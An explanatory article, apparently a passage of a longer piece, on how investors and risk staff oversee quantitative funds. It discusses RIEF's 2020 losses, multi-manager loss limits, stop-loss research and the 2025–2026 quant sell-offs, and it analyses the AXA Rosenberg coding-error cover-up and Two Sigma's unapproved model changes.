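A client could partly check this using only quarterly returns. In the first quarter RIEF lost 14% while the S&P 500 lost almost 20%, so it fell about 0.7 times as far as the market. Institutional Investor later reported from a regulatory filing that RIEF aims for an exposure of 0.4 or less, so the first-quarter loss fits with too little hedging. From April to December the S&P 500 gained 47%, while RIEF must have lost about another 6% to finish the year down 19%. Hedging away all market exposure would explain why RIEF missed the rebound, but not why it lost money. Either RIEF was betting against the market for part of that time or its choice of stocks also lost money, and a client had good reason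 to ask which.

In December the firm called its recent performance "terrible" but told clients that its model "anticipates" risk-return ratios this bad in a record as long as its own. The formula from Rej and colleagues gives a rough test of that claim. RIEF lost another 9.5% in January 2021, bringing its loss since the start of 2020 to about 27%. A drawdown that deep is within the 5% limit only if the fund's Sharpe ratio was below about 0.56, assuming 10% volatility, or about 0.83, assuming 15%. The firm's reassurance was therefore reasonable only for a fund with a much lower Sharpe ratio than Medallion's reputation might have led clients to expect.

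Investors could have drawn the same warning from RIEF's own record. It fell 35.73% between May 2007 and April 2009, as Institutional Investor reported in early 2021. Since its launch in 2005 it had returned 8.05% a year, against 9.6% for the S&P 500.

Many clients left, withdrawing a net $1.85 billion in December and asking for $1.9 billion in January and $1.65 billion in February. RIEF's assets fell from nearly $36 billion at the beginning of 2020 to just under $20 billion by November 2025, partly because of investment losses.

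RIEF's later results were too mixed to justify anyone's certainty in 2020. It gained 22.7% in 2024, its best year since 2011. In October 2025 it lost 14.39% and RIDA lost 15.6%, the worst monthly losses in recent memory for both. RIEF then gained 12.65% in November, which left it up 2.34% for the year (Taub, 2025, *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*). In October 2026, when many hedge funds lost money, RIEF gained 6% and RIDA 4.6%, bringing their gains for the year to 12.3% and 22.4% (Hedgeweek, *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*). The model had evidently not failed for good in 2020, but clients still had reasons to leave a fund that could swing this much and had lagged an index fund.

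### What Medallion's gain did and did not show

The gap in returns between the staff's fund and the clients' funds caused understandable resentment. Jim Simons, the firm's founder, made $2.6 billion in 2020, and Bloomberg noted that he was the only one of the 15 best-paid hedge-fund managers whose clients did not make money. The gap does not by itself show that Renaissance kept its good model and sold the bad one.

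The 2020 results alone do not support this, because the two funds trade very differently. A Medallion investor told Institutional Investor that RIEF holds its positions for six months to a year, while Medallion trades much faster, adapts sooner and borrows more. The investor therefore saw no reason for the two funds' returns to move together. This investor had a strong incentive to defend the firm, but the argument is sound. Fast strategies can also handle only a limited amount of money. Renaissance removed Medallion's last outside investors in 2005 and has tried to limit the fund's size, which Bloomberg puts at about $10 billion. If Medallion had accepted RIEF's $36 billion as well, its own trades would have moved prices against it.

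Medallion's gain was useful evidence against a general breakdown in the software or senior management that the funds shared, since such a breakdown would probably have hurt Medallion too. The gain was very little help in judging whether RIEF's slower signals still worked. For the same reason, Medallion's record had never been a good argument for buying RIEF.

The arrangement creates a conflict of interest even if nobody abuses it, because staff who own a closed fund have an incentive to give it the best researchers and new signals. Renaissance Technologies disclosed in a brochure that its funds for employees' money invest in RIEF and RIDA as well as Medallion. That is mildly reassuring, but a client would want to know how much these funds invest in each, and could also ask which fund trades first when both are buying the same stock. Renaissance could answer both questions without revealing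 a signal.

### Multi-manager funds: rules in place of judgment

A multi-manager fund divides its capital among many separate trading teams. Millennium Management is one of the largest. Its central risk staff can see every team's positions, but they cannot review the reasoning behind thousands of trades a day, so they rely on limits.

Factor limits restrict how much a team can lose from an influence that many stocks share, such as momentum. If a team may have a momentum exposure of at most 0.05 and recent winners fall 10% relative to recent losers, the team should lose no more than 0.5% of its capital from that move alone. If its exposure drifts up to 0.12, it has to trade until it is back within the limit. Position limits restrict single holdings, so a team that may put at most 3% of its capital into one stock can lose at most 3% if that company goes bankrupt. The risk staff can enforce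 both limits without knowing why the team chose its stocks.

Loss limits are a backstop for risks that the other limits miss. Business Insider, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a Millennium manager who loses $50 million of $1 billion, or 5%, has their capital cut to $500 million. If the manager loses another $25 million, bringing the total loss to 7.5% of the original amount, they will probably lose their job. The fund replaces about 15% to 20% of its staff each year.

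How well this separates good teams from bad ones depends on the volatility of their returns. The table assumes that returns follow a bell curve with 5% volatility and that Millennium never restores a team's capital after a cut. Losses are measured from the starting capital.

| Team's true Sharpe ratio | Capital halved within three years | Dismissed within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 25% |
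| 0.5 | 30% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 13% | 1.5% |

A worthless team is far more likely to be dismissed than a good one, but three-quarters of worthless teams survive three years. The rule limits their losses better than it identifies them. If the teams ran at 10% volatility instead, the chances of dismissal would rise to 56%, 30% and 13%, and Millennium would dismiss many good teams. Tight loss levels therefore work only for teams with small, steady swings, and factor limits keep the swings small. The fund can then borrow to raise the return on the whole collection of teams.

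Hedgeweek reports that Millennium makes exceptions to its published loss levels and also acts before a team reaches them. Hedgeweek's *Millennium axes star trader after less than a year* describes a well-known trader who left within a year after reportedly exceeding risk limits several times, without reaching the loss level. Other large firms rely less on fixed levels. According to eFinancialCareers, Citadel has no strict stop-loss, and Balyasny says it prefers to discuss losses with its managers.

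Limits also don't cover risks that nobody has listed as a factor. In February 2025, two of Millennium's best traders each lost hundreds of millions of dollars betting on which stocks would join or leave market indexes. Factor models do not normally measure how many other funds have made the same bet.

### When a stop-loss helps

A stop-loss rule commits an investor to leave after a set loss and to return when some condition is met. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, derived when such a rule raises the average return. It changes the result only while the investor is out, so

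gain from the rule = share of time out × (interest on cash − the strategy's expected return during that time).

If returns are independent from one period to the next, past losses don't help predict future ones, so a rule of withdrawing after losses costs the investor money on average. For a strategy that earns 10% when cash pays 4%, being out a fifth of the time costs 1.2 percentage points a year. The rule costs even more if losses tend to reverse, because the investor misses the recovery. In August 2007, funds that sold on Thursday missed Friday's rebound.

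A stop-loss rule can help if losses tend to continue. Kaminski and Lo show that, for reasonable settings, it helps if the correlation between one month's return and the next is at least as large as the monthly Sharpe ratio. A better strategy therefore needs a stronger correlation for the rule to help. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 has a monthly ratio of 0.29, so its returns would need a correlation of at least 0.29, which is high.

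A model that can die is a different case, and it is the one allocators have in mind. Kaminski and Lo treat the strategy as switching between a good state and a bad one. The rule raises the average return if the strategy is in its bad state for at least this share of the time that the investor is out:

(good return − cash return) ÷ (good return − bad return).

With the numbers from the earlier example and cash at 4%, the break-even probability that the model is dead is (10 − 4) ÷ (10 − 0), or 60%. After its 10% loss, the model was 53% likely to be dead, so moving to cash would slightly lower the expected return. But trading a dead model still incurs costs. If it loses 5% a year instead of earning zero, the break-even probability falls to 40%, and the same 10% loss makes the model 62% likely to be dead, so the allocator should withdraw. The decision can therefore depend on trading costs, which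 the manager can report without disclosing any signals.

Kaminski and Lo also tested stop-loss rules on S&P 500 futures from 1993 to 2011. Rules that reacted to short-term losses lowered returns over a wide range of settings, but rules that worked over a month or longer could do better. In one version, the return rose by 1.5% and volatility fell by 5%, but this was one of many combinations they tried, and the results exclude trading costs. The study also concerns a stock index, which cannot lose its edge the way a trading model can. Research Affiliates applies stop-losses to whole quantitative strategies as well as to individual positions, which is closer to an allocator's problem.

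### The quantitative losses of 2025

RIEF lost 5.1% in July 2025, its second losing month in a row, but was still up 5.6% for the year, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies suffers another tough month amid quant headwinds* (2025). An investor who sold after any monthly loss above 5% would have left then and avoided a further loss of about 3%, since RIEF was up only 2.34% for the year by the end of November. An investor with a 10% limit would have stayed until the end of October, taken the 14.39% loss, and then missed the 12.65% rebound. The 5% limit did better this time mainly because it was just below July's loss, and a 5.5% limit would have had the same result as the 10% one.

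No monthly rule could have been triggered in time to avoid October's loss. Hedgeweek reports that RIEF was already down about 15% by 10 October, weeks before the month-end figures were available.

Comparing RIEF with its peers was more informative than the size of its loss. When Hedgeweek published those figures, quantitative long-short funds had lost an average of 1.7% in October, so the typical quantitative fund did not share most of RIEF's loss. A Morgan Stanley basket of stocks with strong momentum had fallen 11.3% in five days. RIEF may have had a much larger momentum exposure than other funds, and a client who knew that exposure could have estimated how much of the loss it explained. A losing bet on momentum would have been a reason to discuss risk limits with Renaissance, but an unexplained loss would have been more worrying.

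### The sell-offs of 2026

In 2026, different kinds of hedge funds began to lose money on the same days. Goldman Sachs tracks three groups among its prime-brokerage clients: stock pickers, systematic funds and multi-strategy funds (most of which use the multi-manager structure). From the Covid crash to the end of 2025, there was no day on which all three lost more than 0.8%. In 2026 all three did so on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October, according to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). If each group lost that much on one day in 50, independently of the others, all three would do so on the same day about once in 500 years.

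*Inflows Do Not Diversify a Crowded Book* (2026) reports larger losses a week later, on 22 October, when stock pickers lost 1.4%, systematic funds 1.3% and multi-strategy funds 1.9%. The multi-strategy funds lost the most even though they had the strictest limits. Those limits are meant to remove shared risks from each team, but borrowing magnifies any shared risk that remains. In this case the shared risk was artificial intelligence, which links chip makers, power companies and cloud providers, though a conventional risk model may place them in separate industries. Hedge funds had been selling a Goldman basket of about 100 such stocks since 8 October.

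Several firms then cut the teams that had lost money. Walleye Capital lost 5.9% in October, its worst month since March 2020, and let go a substantial share of its internal stock-picking team, according to *A Hedge Fund Drawdown Is Not a Credit Recalibration* (2026). Engineers Gate dismissed most of a stock-picking unit that held about 14% of its positions. Millennium withdrew more than $1.5 billion from two outside managers who traded under its risk limits. These decisions protected the firms from further losses by the same people. Nobody knows yet whether the teams had lost their edge or had lost money only because they held the same stocks as everyone else.

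The losses in China show why an overseer should subtract the market's return before judging a model. All six kinds of long-only quantitative strategy tracked by China Merchants Futures lost more than 10% in October, according to Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026). Funds tracking the CSI 1000, an index of smaller Chinese companies, lost 16.7%. Clients had chosen to hold the market and were paying the models for the difference from the index, so a stop-loss on the total return would have punished managers mostly for a fall in the index.

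That difference was also negative for all six strategies in October, by as much as 4.4 percentage points. Market-neutral funds, which had hedged out market movements, lost 3% to 5%. A shared cause such as crowding is more plausible than so many separate signals ceasing to work in the same month. Some of the strategies were still well ahead for the year, with those tied to the CSI 2000 ahead by 18.5 points. An allocator would have had a reason to leave or to stay depending on whether it looked only at October or at the whole year.

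### Whether the rules make everyone sell together

A loss limit that protects one team can hurt others with the same positions, as forced selling did in August 2007. *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (2026) models this effect for stop-loss orders on a single asset. Suppose that every 1% fall in a group of stocks triggers $2 billion of selling, and that every $1 billion sold lowers prices by 0.4%. A 1% fall then causes a further 0.8%, which causes 0.64%, and so on, until the total reaches 5%. If buyers withdraw and the effect of $1 billion rises to 0.6%, each 1% fall causes another 1.2%. Each round of selling is then larger than the last, until few positions with nearby limits remain.

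The danger is therefore greatest when many investors have limits at similar levels and trading is thin. Using different models does not prevent this, since two funds can have quite different code and still buy the same stocks after good news and sell them after losses, as *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) points out. The paper proposes charging each model for the part of its portfolio that overlaps with others, because a fund otherwise has no reason to count the losses its exit causes elsewhere. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has warned that correlated trading and aggressive risk management at multi-manager funds could worsen market stress, according to Hedgeweek's *BoE's Bailey warns of potential multi-strat stability risks*.

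Events in autumn 2026 are consistent with this worry. In the first week of November, hedge funds cut their risk in stocks at the fastest pace in more than a decade (Hedgeweek, *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*). In the week to 20 November, they lost more than 3% on average and reduced leverage again (Hedgeweek, *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*).

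But loss levels at multi-manager funds were probably not the main cause. Investors had new doubts about the value of AI companies, and Nvidia's shares fell 23% in that November week. The largest reported rule-based selling came from volatility-control funds, which hold fewer stocks when prices swing more. If such a fund aims for 10% volatility and the market's volatility doubles from 20% to 40%, it must cut its stock holdings from 50% of its capital to 25%. These funds sold about $400 billion of stocks between mid-October and late November, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*. The $1.5 billion that Millennium took back from two managers is much smaller, though it excludes sales by Millennium's own teams and similar firms.

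Some investors cited by Hedgeweek believe that central limits make markets safer because a fund that trims early is less likely to face a disorderly liquidation later, although they concede that nobody can easily monitor crowding and borrowing across the whole system. Their argument holds for limits that act before a loss. A factor limit makes a team reduce a growing exposure while others are still willing to buy, whereas a loss level makes it sell after prices have fallen. Cutting positions in several small steps also puts less pressure on the market than halving them after a 5% loss.

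An investor in a multi-manager fund can ask how many of its teams are close to a loss limit, and how much they would have to sell if each lost another 2%. The fund's risk staff can work this out from positions and limits without knowing anything about the teams' models, though they can't tell how much other firms would be selling on the same day.

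## AXA Rosenberg: a coding error hidden from clients

A limit on shared risk protects investors only if the software applies it. At AXA Rosenberg, a stock manager based in Orinda, California, the software largely failed to account for such risks from 2007 to 2009. Barr Rosenberg, a former finance professor at Berkeley, founded the business in 1985. The French insurer AXA bought half of it in 1999 and later raised its stake to 75%. By 2007 the firm managed $135 billion for pension funds and other investors, according to the Stanford case study *Risk Management Breakdown at AXA Rosenberg* (Larcker and Tayan, 2013).

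### Decimals read as percentages

The firm's research center began using a new risk model in April 2007, according to the SEC order, though court papers in a later investor lawsuit date the error to January (Insurance Journal, 2011). Two programmers wrote the code that linked the new model to the optimizer. Some parts of the model sent their estimates as percentages and others as decimals. The code failed to convert the decimals to match, so the optimizer gave far too little weight to common factors such as industry risk. The error affected more than 54 factors, according to *In re AXA Rosenberg Investor Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers, BLB&G.

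The following numbers are an illustration, not the firm's own. Suppose every bank stock has a specific risk of 20%, unrelated to that of other banks, and a shared industry risk of 5%. The optimizer receives these as 20 and 0.05 and takes both for percentages. For one stock the true variance is 20² + 5² = 425, which means a volatility of 20.6%. The optimizer calculates 20² + 0.05² = 400.0025, or 20.0%. In a larger portfolio, good and bad news about individual banks tends to cancel out, but the industry risk remains:

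| Equal holdings of | True volatility | Volatility as the optimizer reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bank stock | 20.6% | 20.0% |
| 25 bank stocks | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 400 bank stocks | 5.1% | 1.0% |

The mistake is barely noticeable in one stock but becomes enormous across 400. The firm's portfolios held more than 500 stocks, according to a slide presentation by Doole (2007), of the firm's London research center.

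Squaring probably also explains why accounts of the error differ. Pittman writes that some factors apparently received a hundredth of their intended weight, while Larcker and Tayan describe some risks as too small "by a factor of ten thousand". Variance is the square of volatility, so if volatility is read at a hundredth of its true size, the variance comes out at a ten-thousandth.

The error had much the same effect as leaving these factors out of the risk model. According to Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg discovers coding error in risk program*, the firm eventually told clients in a letter that the error had left the optimizer to rely on other controls.

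### From discovery to disclosure

In June 2009 a researcher compared the next version of the risk model with the one in use, got results he did not expect, and traced them to the missing conversion. He urged an immediate fix. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), Rosenberg, then the firm's chairman and owner of a 21% interest, wanted to wait for the new version and told the staff to keep quiet. When the researcher asked whether to tell the global chief investment officer, Rosenberg said no. Rosenberg and the firm later settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

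| Date | Who learned of the error |
|---|---|
| Late June 2009 | Rosenberg, the research director and a few researchers |
| September 2009 | A research team in London and some senior officers |
| Late November 2009 | The global chief executive |
| 31 March 2010 | SEC examiners, on the day they arrived for an inspection |
| 15 April 2010 | Clients |

The firm repaired its US portfolios in September and the rest by early November, so the chief executive found out only after the repairs were complete. It is less clear when the chief investment officer found out, but Larcker and Tayan write that he heard in June. Investor Daily's *AXA Rosenberg funds downgraded* reports that an outside review found he had not followed the firm's policy on reporting problems.

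By 2008, Pittman writes, clients were already complaining about poor returns and about how much their portfolios held in particular industries. By early 2009 these complaints had led the London team to start testing the model. The team discussed its findings with the researcher who later discovered the error and was then ordered not to reveal it. By August the team was close to finding the error, and in early September staff at the research center admitted it.

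Meanwhile the firm gave its clients other explanations. In July it blamed market volatility for one client's results, and in August it assured a mutual-fund client that the common-factor controls were working.

Professional fund analysts did not know about the error either. By February 2010, the chief executive had known about it for over two months. That month, the Morningstar analyst Prineas praised the fund's "rigorous, well implemented quantitative process" in *AXA Rosenberg American* (2010), though he did not consider the fund a strong choice overall. He could describe how the firm said the process worked, but he had no way of knowing that part of it was broken.

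### Why the firm's own checks failed

Nobody independent of the two programmers reviewed their code. A reviewer could have caught the error even without reading the code, by doubling the risk model's estimate of oil-industry risk and running the optimizer again. The faulty optimizer would have hardly changed the portfolio's bet on oil companies, when it should have cut that bet sharply.

The firm ran simulations before the launch, but they did not reveal the error. Larcker and Tayan plausibly explain that the board had agreed in 2007 to take more risk because clients wanted higher returns, so the increased risk in the simulations looked right. The firm needed to specify how much risk it expected before running the test. For example, if the board had intended volatility relative to the benchmark to rise from 3% to 4%, a simulated figure of 6% would have failed.

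Only Rosenberg and a "micro group" of trusted staff had full access to the model and its code. The research center also spent more than a decade moving its software to Eiffel, an obscure programming language, and AXA's auditors could not audit the transfer effectively. The firm told clients that its internal controls covered the center, but its internal audit program did not. Pittman points out that separate research groups are common at quantitative managers. But secrecy did not prevent the firm from giving one outside reviewer access.

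An investment committee was supposed to approve changes to the model, but it rarely met. It met on 24 September 2009 and approved the repair, although some members did not know that there was an error.

In early October a director asked about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The London team had already known about the error for a month, so the directors could have learned the truth by asking someone who did not work for Rosenberg. But he was hard to challenge because he had appointed half the board and sat on a separate body that broke its deadlocks.

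The firm's escalation policy required staff to tell the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel about any control failure that cost $25,000 or could cost $100,000. The eventual loss was more than 8,000 times the lower figure, but the people who knew about the error made only a rudimentary estimate of its effect. Requiring them to report any error in a live risk control before estimating its cost would have given them less room to decide that the policy didn't apply.

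The SEC's settlement required an anonymous channel for reporting violations and made the head of the research center answer to the chief executive. The SEC (2012) later explained that it had credited one senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive, and had taken no action against him.

SEC officials also wanted compliance staff to help develop models. The law firm Cadwalader, in its memo *Quantitative Investment Models and Compliance Policies and Procedures* (2011), doubted that compliance staff have the skills. They probably don't, but a compliance officer who can't read Eiffel code can still check that the committee has met and that someone other than the code's author has approved it. A record of those meetings and approvals would also help expose deliberate changes, such as those an employee later made at the hedge fund Two Sigma. US bank regulators also expect banks'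 models to be validated independently.

### What the error cost

Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, estimated how much extra factor exposure the error had given each account each month, and how much that exposure had earned or lost. If an account held an extra 3% in banks and banks trailed the market by 10% that month, the error cost the account 0.3%. Cornerstone found losses of about $217 million in 608 of the firm's 1,421 portfolios, an average of roughly $357,000 each.

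The firm repaid that amount and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. In 2012 a court approved a further $65 million settlement with investors.

Larcker and Tayan calculate that the losses came to about 0.22% of the assets the firm managed. The other 57% of portfolios were unaffected or gained. These mixed results are unsurprising, because losing a risk control makes bets larger but not necessarily worse. They also made the error hard to detect from returns. If an account's return typically differs from its benchmark's by 3% a year, chance alone would produce a typical difference of about 4.7% over two and a half years, more than twenty times the average loss.

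Pittman, whose former law firm had represented AXA Rosenberg, argues that the SEC exaggerated the importance of the error. Many quantitative managers did badly in the financial crisis, and managers whose models had no error also bought bank stocks that looked cheap. He is probably right that the error caused only a small part of the clients' disappointing results, although Larcker and Tayan report that the firm's results deteriorated relative to those of other quantitative managers. He also objects that the firm had to compensate clients for the whole period from 2007, even though most of the alleged misconduct began with the concealment in 2009.

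He argues more broadly that coding errors are unavoidable and that managers should not have to disclose most of them. That is reasonable for ordinary bugs, since a client would learn little from a list of hundreds. But this error disabled a control that the firm had described to its clients, who were already asking about the consequences.

Many clients left after learning of the error. Pension funds in Los Angeles, Ohio, Florida and Fresno dismissed the firm within weeks, according to Berman Tabacco's *AXA Rosenberg Case Rattles Investors* (2010). Vanguard removed it from three funds, though a Vanguard executive said there was "no one issue" behind the decision (Financial Planning's *Vanguard Kicks AXA Off Three Funds*). AXA Rosenberg's assets under management fell from at least $70 billion when the news broke to $20 billion within about nine months. At an assumed annual fee of 0.3%, losing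 $50 billion of assets would reduce a manager's revenue by $150 million a year, so the firm may well have lost more money by hiding the error than its clients lost from the error itself.

### What a client could have demanded

The firm had told outsiders how far it expected its portfolios to differ from the benchmark. Doole's slides, dated 24 April 2007, give ranges of plus or minus 5 percentage points for an industry and plus or minus 2 points for a country or a single stock. A client with a separately managed account could check the industry range in an afternoon, without knowing anything about the model, by adding up its holdings by industry from the custodian's list and comparing the totals with the index. If banks made up 12% of the index and 18% of the account, the account would be outside the stated range.

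Staying inside the ranges would not have been enough to show that the model was working properly. If the typical gap between an account's industry weights and the index tripled from 1 point to 3, its risk from industry bets would roughly triple, even if no gap reached 5 points. Clients therefore also needed to track the gaps over time.

The slides also describe a process that looks for the cheapest stocks within each industry and keeps deviations from the benchmark small. New Zealand's state pension fund had hired the firm in 2006 for a market-neutral strategy whose excess returns were to come entirely from stock selection, according to Scoop's *Fund Awards A New Mandate to AXA Rosenberg*. A client given such a description could measure how much of its returns came from industry weights and how much from choosing stocks within industries. For example, if banks trail the benchmark by 30%,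 an account that is 4 percentage points overweight in banks loses 1.2 percentage points relative to the benchmark from that overweight, however well the manager chooses among banks. If most of the losses came from industry weights, the manager was not running the strategy it had described.

These comparisons could have alerted clients in 2007, perhaps a year before the complaints that Pittman describes, but they would not have identified the cause. The firm could have offered innocent explanations, since it had deliberately raised its risk that year and its forecasts may have favored cheap financial stocks. To rule these out, a client could have asked the firm to run the optimizer twice on the same day's data, once normally and once with industry risk switched off, and to show only the resulting industry weights. The second run should produce much larger industry bets in a working system,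 but the error would have made the two runs nearly identical.

Nobody at the firm knew of the error until June 2009, so nobody had a reason to falsify such a test before then. After that, a client needed a measurement that did not depend on the research center. The client could have run its holdings through a commercial risk model, such as one from Barra, another company Rosenberg had founded. In the bank illustration, an outside model would have given a volatility of 5.1%, compared with the optimizer's 1.0%. The firm's risk managers could have done the same check with the firm's own risk model, because according to the SEC, the error was in how the optimizer handled that model's estimates.

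A client could also have required the manager by contract to announce each new version of the model and to report any error that disabled a risk control the manager had described. Under the first requirement, clients would have known the date of the April 2007 launch and could have compared the periods before and after it.

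## Two Sigma: unapproved changes to live models

A manager can announce only the model changes it knows about. At Two Sigma, a New York hedge-fund firm, a researcher changed fourteen live models over 21 months without approval, according to an SEC order of January 2025. The firm settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. It managed about $60 billion and had around 2,000 employees when the changes became public (Zuckerman and Chung, 2023, *Hedge Fund Two Sigma Is Hit by Trading Scandal*).

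### Settings in an unlocked database

Two Sigma stored the code of each approved model in a locked file. The file could also hold a simple model's parameters, but machine-learning models had far too many, so the firm stored theirs in a separate database that many employees could edit.

Changing a parameter can affect a model as much as changing a line of code. Suppose the code multiplies each forecast by a number stored in the database, and somebody changes that number from 1 to 3. Each forecast triples, but anyone who inspects the locked file will still find the code that the firm approved.

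One person close to the matter told Zuckerman and Chung that the researcher had adjusted only the models' calibration, not the models themselves. That distinction makes little sense if a calibration can change what the firm buys. Aaron Brown, an industry veteran with no knowledge of the case, told them that well-run firms require disclosure and approval for both kinds of change.

### What a decorrelation parameter does

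Two Sigma combined the forecasts of many models, so a new one was most useful if it predicted something the others missed. The firm approved new models partly for their low correlation with existing ones. A decorrelation parameter sets how much of the overlap a model removes from its own forecast. In a simplified version with two models,

final forecast = raw forecast − d × b × existing model's forecast.

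Here b is how much the new model's raw forecast typically rises when the existing model's forecast rises by one point, and d is the decorrelation parameter, between 0 and 1.

Suppose b is 0.9, the existing model predicts a 2% gain for a stock, and the new model's raw forecast is 2.3%. The existing model accounts for 1.8 points of the raw forecast. The new model's final forecast is the remaining 0.5% if d is 1 and the full 2.3% if d is 0. If the firm adds the two models' forecasts together, changing d from 1 to 0 raises the total from 2.5% to 4.3%, and the firm buys much more of the stock with no new information about it.

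If the two raw forecasts vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9, the setting has this effect:

| Decorrelation parameter d | Correlation with the existing model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.90 |

Halving the parameter d restores four-fifths of the original correlation. A researcher could therefore get a model approved with d at 1, lower d afterward, and leave the firm running a near copy of a model it already had.

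Copies also defeat the purpose of running many models, just as spreading money over several funds did little good in August 2007. If a firm divides its money equally among fourteen models and sets its borrowing as if they were uncorrelated, a correlation of 0.5 between each pair would give it nearly three times the risk it intended.

### Four years of warnings

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 or earlier | Employees recognize that the open database is a weakness |
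| November 2021 | The researcher's unapproved changes begin |
| May 2022 | An employee overwrites parameters by accident |
| August 2023 | The firm begins monitoring and finds the changes |
| October 2023 | The firm tells its clients |
| January 2025 | The SEC announces its settlement with the firm |

The first warnings came more than two and a half years before the first unapproved change, and the accident in May 2022 confirmed the danger. If the firm had then compared every live parameter with its approved value, it would probably have found the first altered models 15 months earlier than it did, before it set the researcher's pay for 2022.

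The firm had a procedure for filing tickets about parameter changes, but nobody reviewed them. Such a procedure can help honest staff keep track of their work, but it can't stop someone from changing a parameter without filing a ticket.

According to Zuckerman and Chung, executives learned of the changes in the summer of 2023 because some models were more correlated than expected. Correlation is easy to measure. If two unrelated models each forecast 2,000 stocks, chance typically produces a correlation of only about 0.02 between their forecasts. The real margin of error is larger because forecasts for similar stocks tend to move together, but a jump from 0 to 0.46 should still be obvious within days.

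### Gains for some funds and losses for others

The changes earned some funds over $400 million more than they would otherwise have made and cost others about $165 million. Two Sigma had told clients in 2023 that the figures were $450 million and $170 million. The funds that earned less did not necessarily lose money, since these figures are differences from what the funds would have earned with the approved models. The firm repaid the $165 million during the SEC's investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties (SEC, 2025).

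By the firm's own figures, the changes left its funds $280 million better off overall. Levine (2023) argued in his Bloomberg column *Money Stuff* that the changes had presumably added risk, and that for a firm trying to earn uncorrelated returns, "sometimes higher returns are a leading indicator of trouble." Investors cannot tell from returns alone whether a gain came from a better forecast or from a doubled bet that happened to win.

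An adviser also cannot offset one client's loss with another's gain. Some of the funds that gained held money belonging to Two Sigma's executives and employees, while clients bore most of the losses. When the SEC and prosecutors later announced charges, neither accused anyone of steering profits to staff. The funds' results may have differed because they used different mixes of models. A client would still want to know that the firm investigates an unexplained gain in an employees' fund as promptly as an unexplained loss in a client's.

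### The charges against Jian Wu

The January 2025 order was a settlement with the firm, so no court tested its findings, and the researcher was not a party to it. On 11 September 2025, federal prosecutors announced the indictment of Jian Wu, a former senior vice president, on charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The SEC sued him the same day.

In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that Wu told the firm his models were producing unique forecasts after he had changed them to effectively replicate other models' forecasts. The SEC wants him to return his gains, pay a penalty and leave the investment-advice business. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, also alleges that Wu tested models on data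 that misrepresented how they would perform after release, and that after the firm discovered his earlier changes, he made more changes to hide them.

Wu denied responsibility well before the charges. In December 2023 he asked a court to make Two Sigma name the employees who had discussed him with investors and journalists. He blamed the losses on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and said researchers commonly changed their models without approval, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). He also said he had no part in deciding whether to use his models in portfolios, according to *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss*.

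The SEC's findings against the firm support his claim that its controls were weak. If unapproved changes were common, that could also bear on whether he meant to deceive anyone. But it would not explain misleading test data or a cover-up, if prosecutors can prove either.

The claims against Wu may not be tested in court soon. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive when they announced the indictment, and Caixin Global's *Chinese Ex-Employee of US Hedge Fund Two Sigma Faces Fraud Charges* (2025) reports that he was believed to have returned to China. Public reports up to early December 2026 mention no arrest, plea or judgment in either case, so the claims about his conduct and motives remain allegations.

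### How pay can reward a copied forecast

Wu's petition gives his pay as $4.2 million in 2020, $2.8 million in 2021 and around $23 million in 2022. Prosecutors call the last figure inflated. Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* reports that the alleged scheme depended on the false impression that his models were generating "unique alpha". Alpha here means profit from forecasting skill.

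Two Sigma has not published its pay formula, but the two-model example shows how such a scheme could work. Suppose a firm earns $100 million on a group of trades and credits each model in proportion to its forecast. With full decorrelation, the new model contributes 0.5 of the 2.5 points and gets credit for $20 million. With no decorrelation, it contributes 2.3 of the 4.3 points and gets credit for $53 million, so its builder appears more than twice as valuable without having added any information.

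The firm could instead pay the builder based on how much the model adds to its profit. In a good year, this would still reward a copy of an existing model, because the copy enlarges bets that are already winning. The firm therefore has to adjust for risk as well. A copy that doubles every position doubles both the gains and the volatility, so the Sharpe ratio stays about the same. But one year's Sharpe ratio is too noisy to set a bonus, so measuring the overlap between forecasts directly would work better.

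A compliance officer with no training in statistics could have treated the jump in pay as a warning. When a researcher's pay rises eightfold in a year, the firm can check that the live versions of that person's models match the approved ones before it pays the bonus. It can also hold back part of the bonus for a few years, which is easier than recovering it from someone who has left the country.

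### Checks that need no view of the signal

The most direct protection is to let researchers propose changes to live parameters but not make them. A second person approves each proposal, and only the release software can write to the database. Both people need to know what is changing, who asked for it and whether it went through the required tests, but they don't need to be right about whether the signal will make money.

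Two Sigma could also have taken a digital fingerprint of each parameter file at approval. A standard program reduces a file of any size to a short string of characters, and altering even one digit in the file produces a different string. If the firm recalculates the string every night, a clerk can compare it with the one recorded at approval and detect a change by the next morning.

Machine-learning models are harder to check this way because firms regularly retrain them on new data, which legitimately changes thousands of parameters at once. A fingerprint of the whole model would raise so many alarms that staff would learn to ignore them. The firm can instead lock the few design settings, such as the decorrelation parameter, and let only a scheduled program update the rest. It can also run a copy of the approved version alongside the live one, with the same data and retraining schedule.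 The two sets of forecasts should agree almost exactly, so a drop in their correlation to 0.8 would require an explanation.

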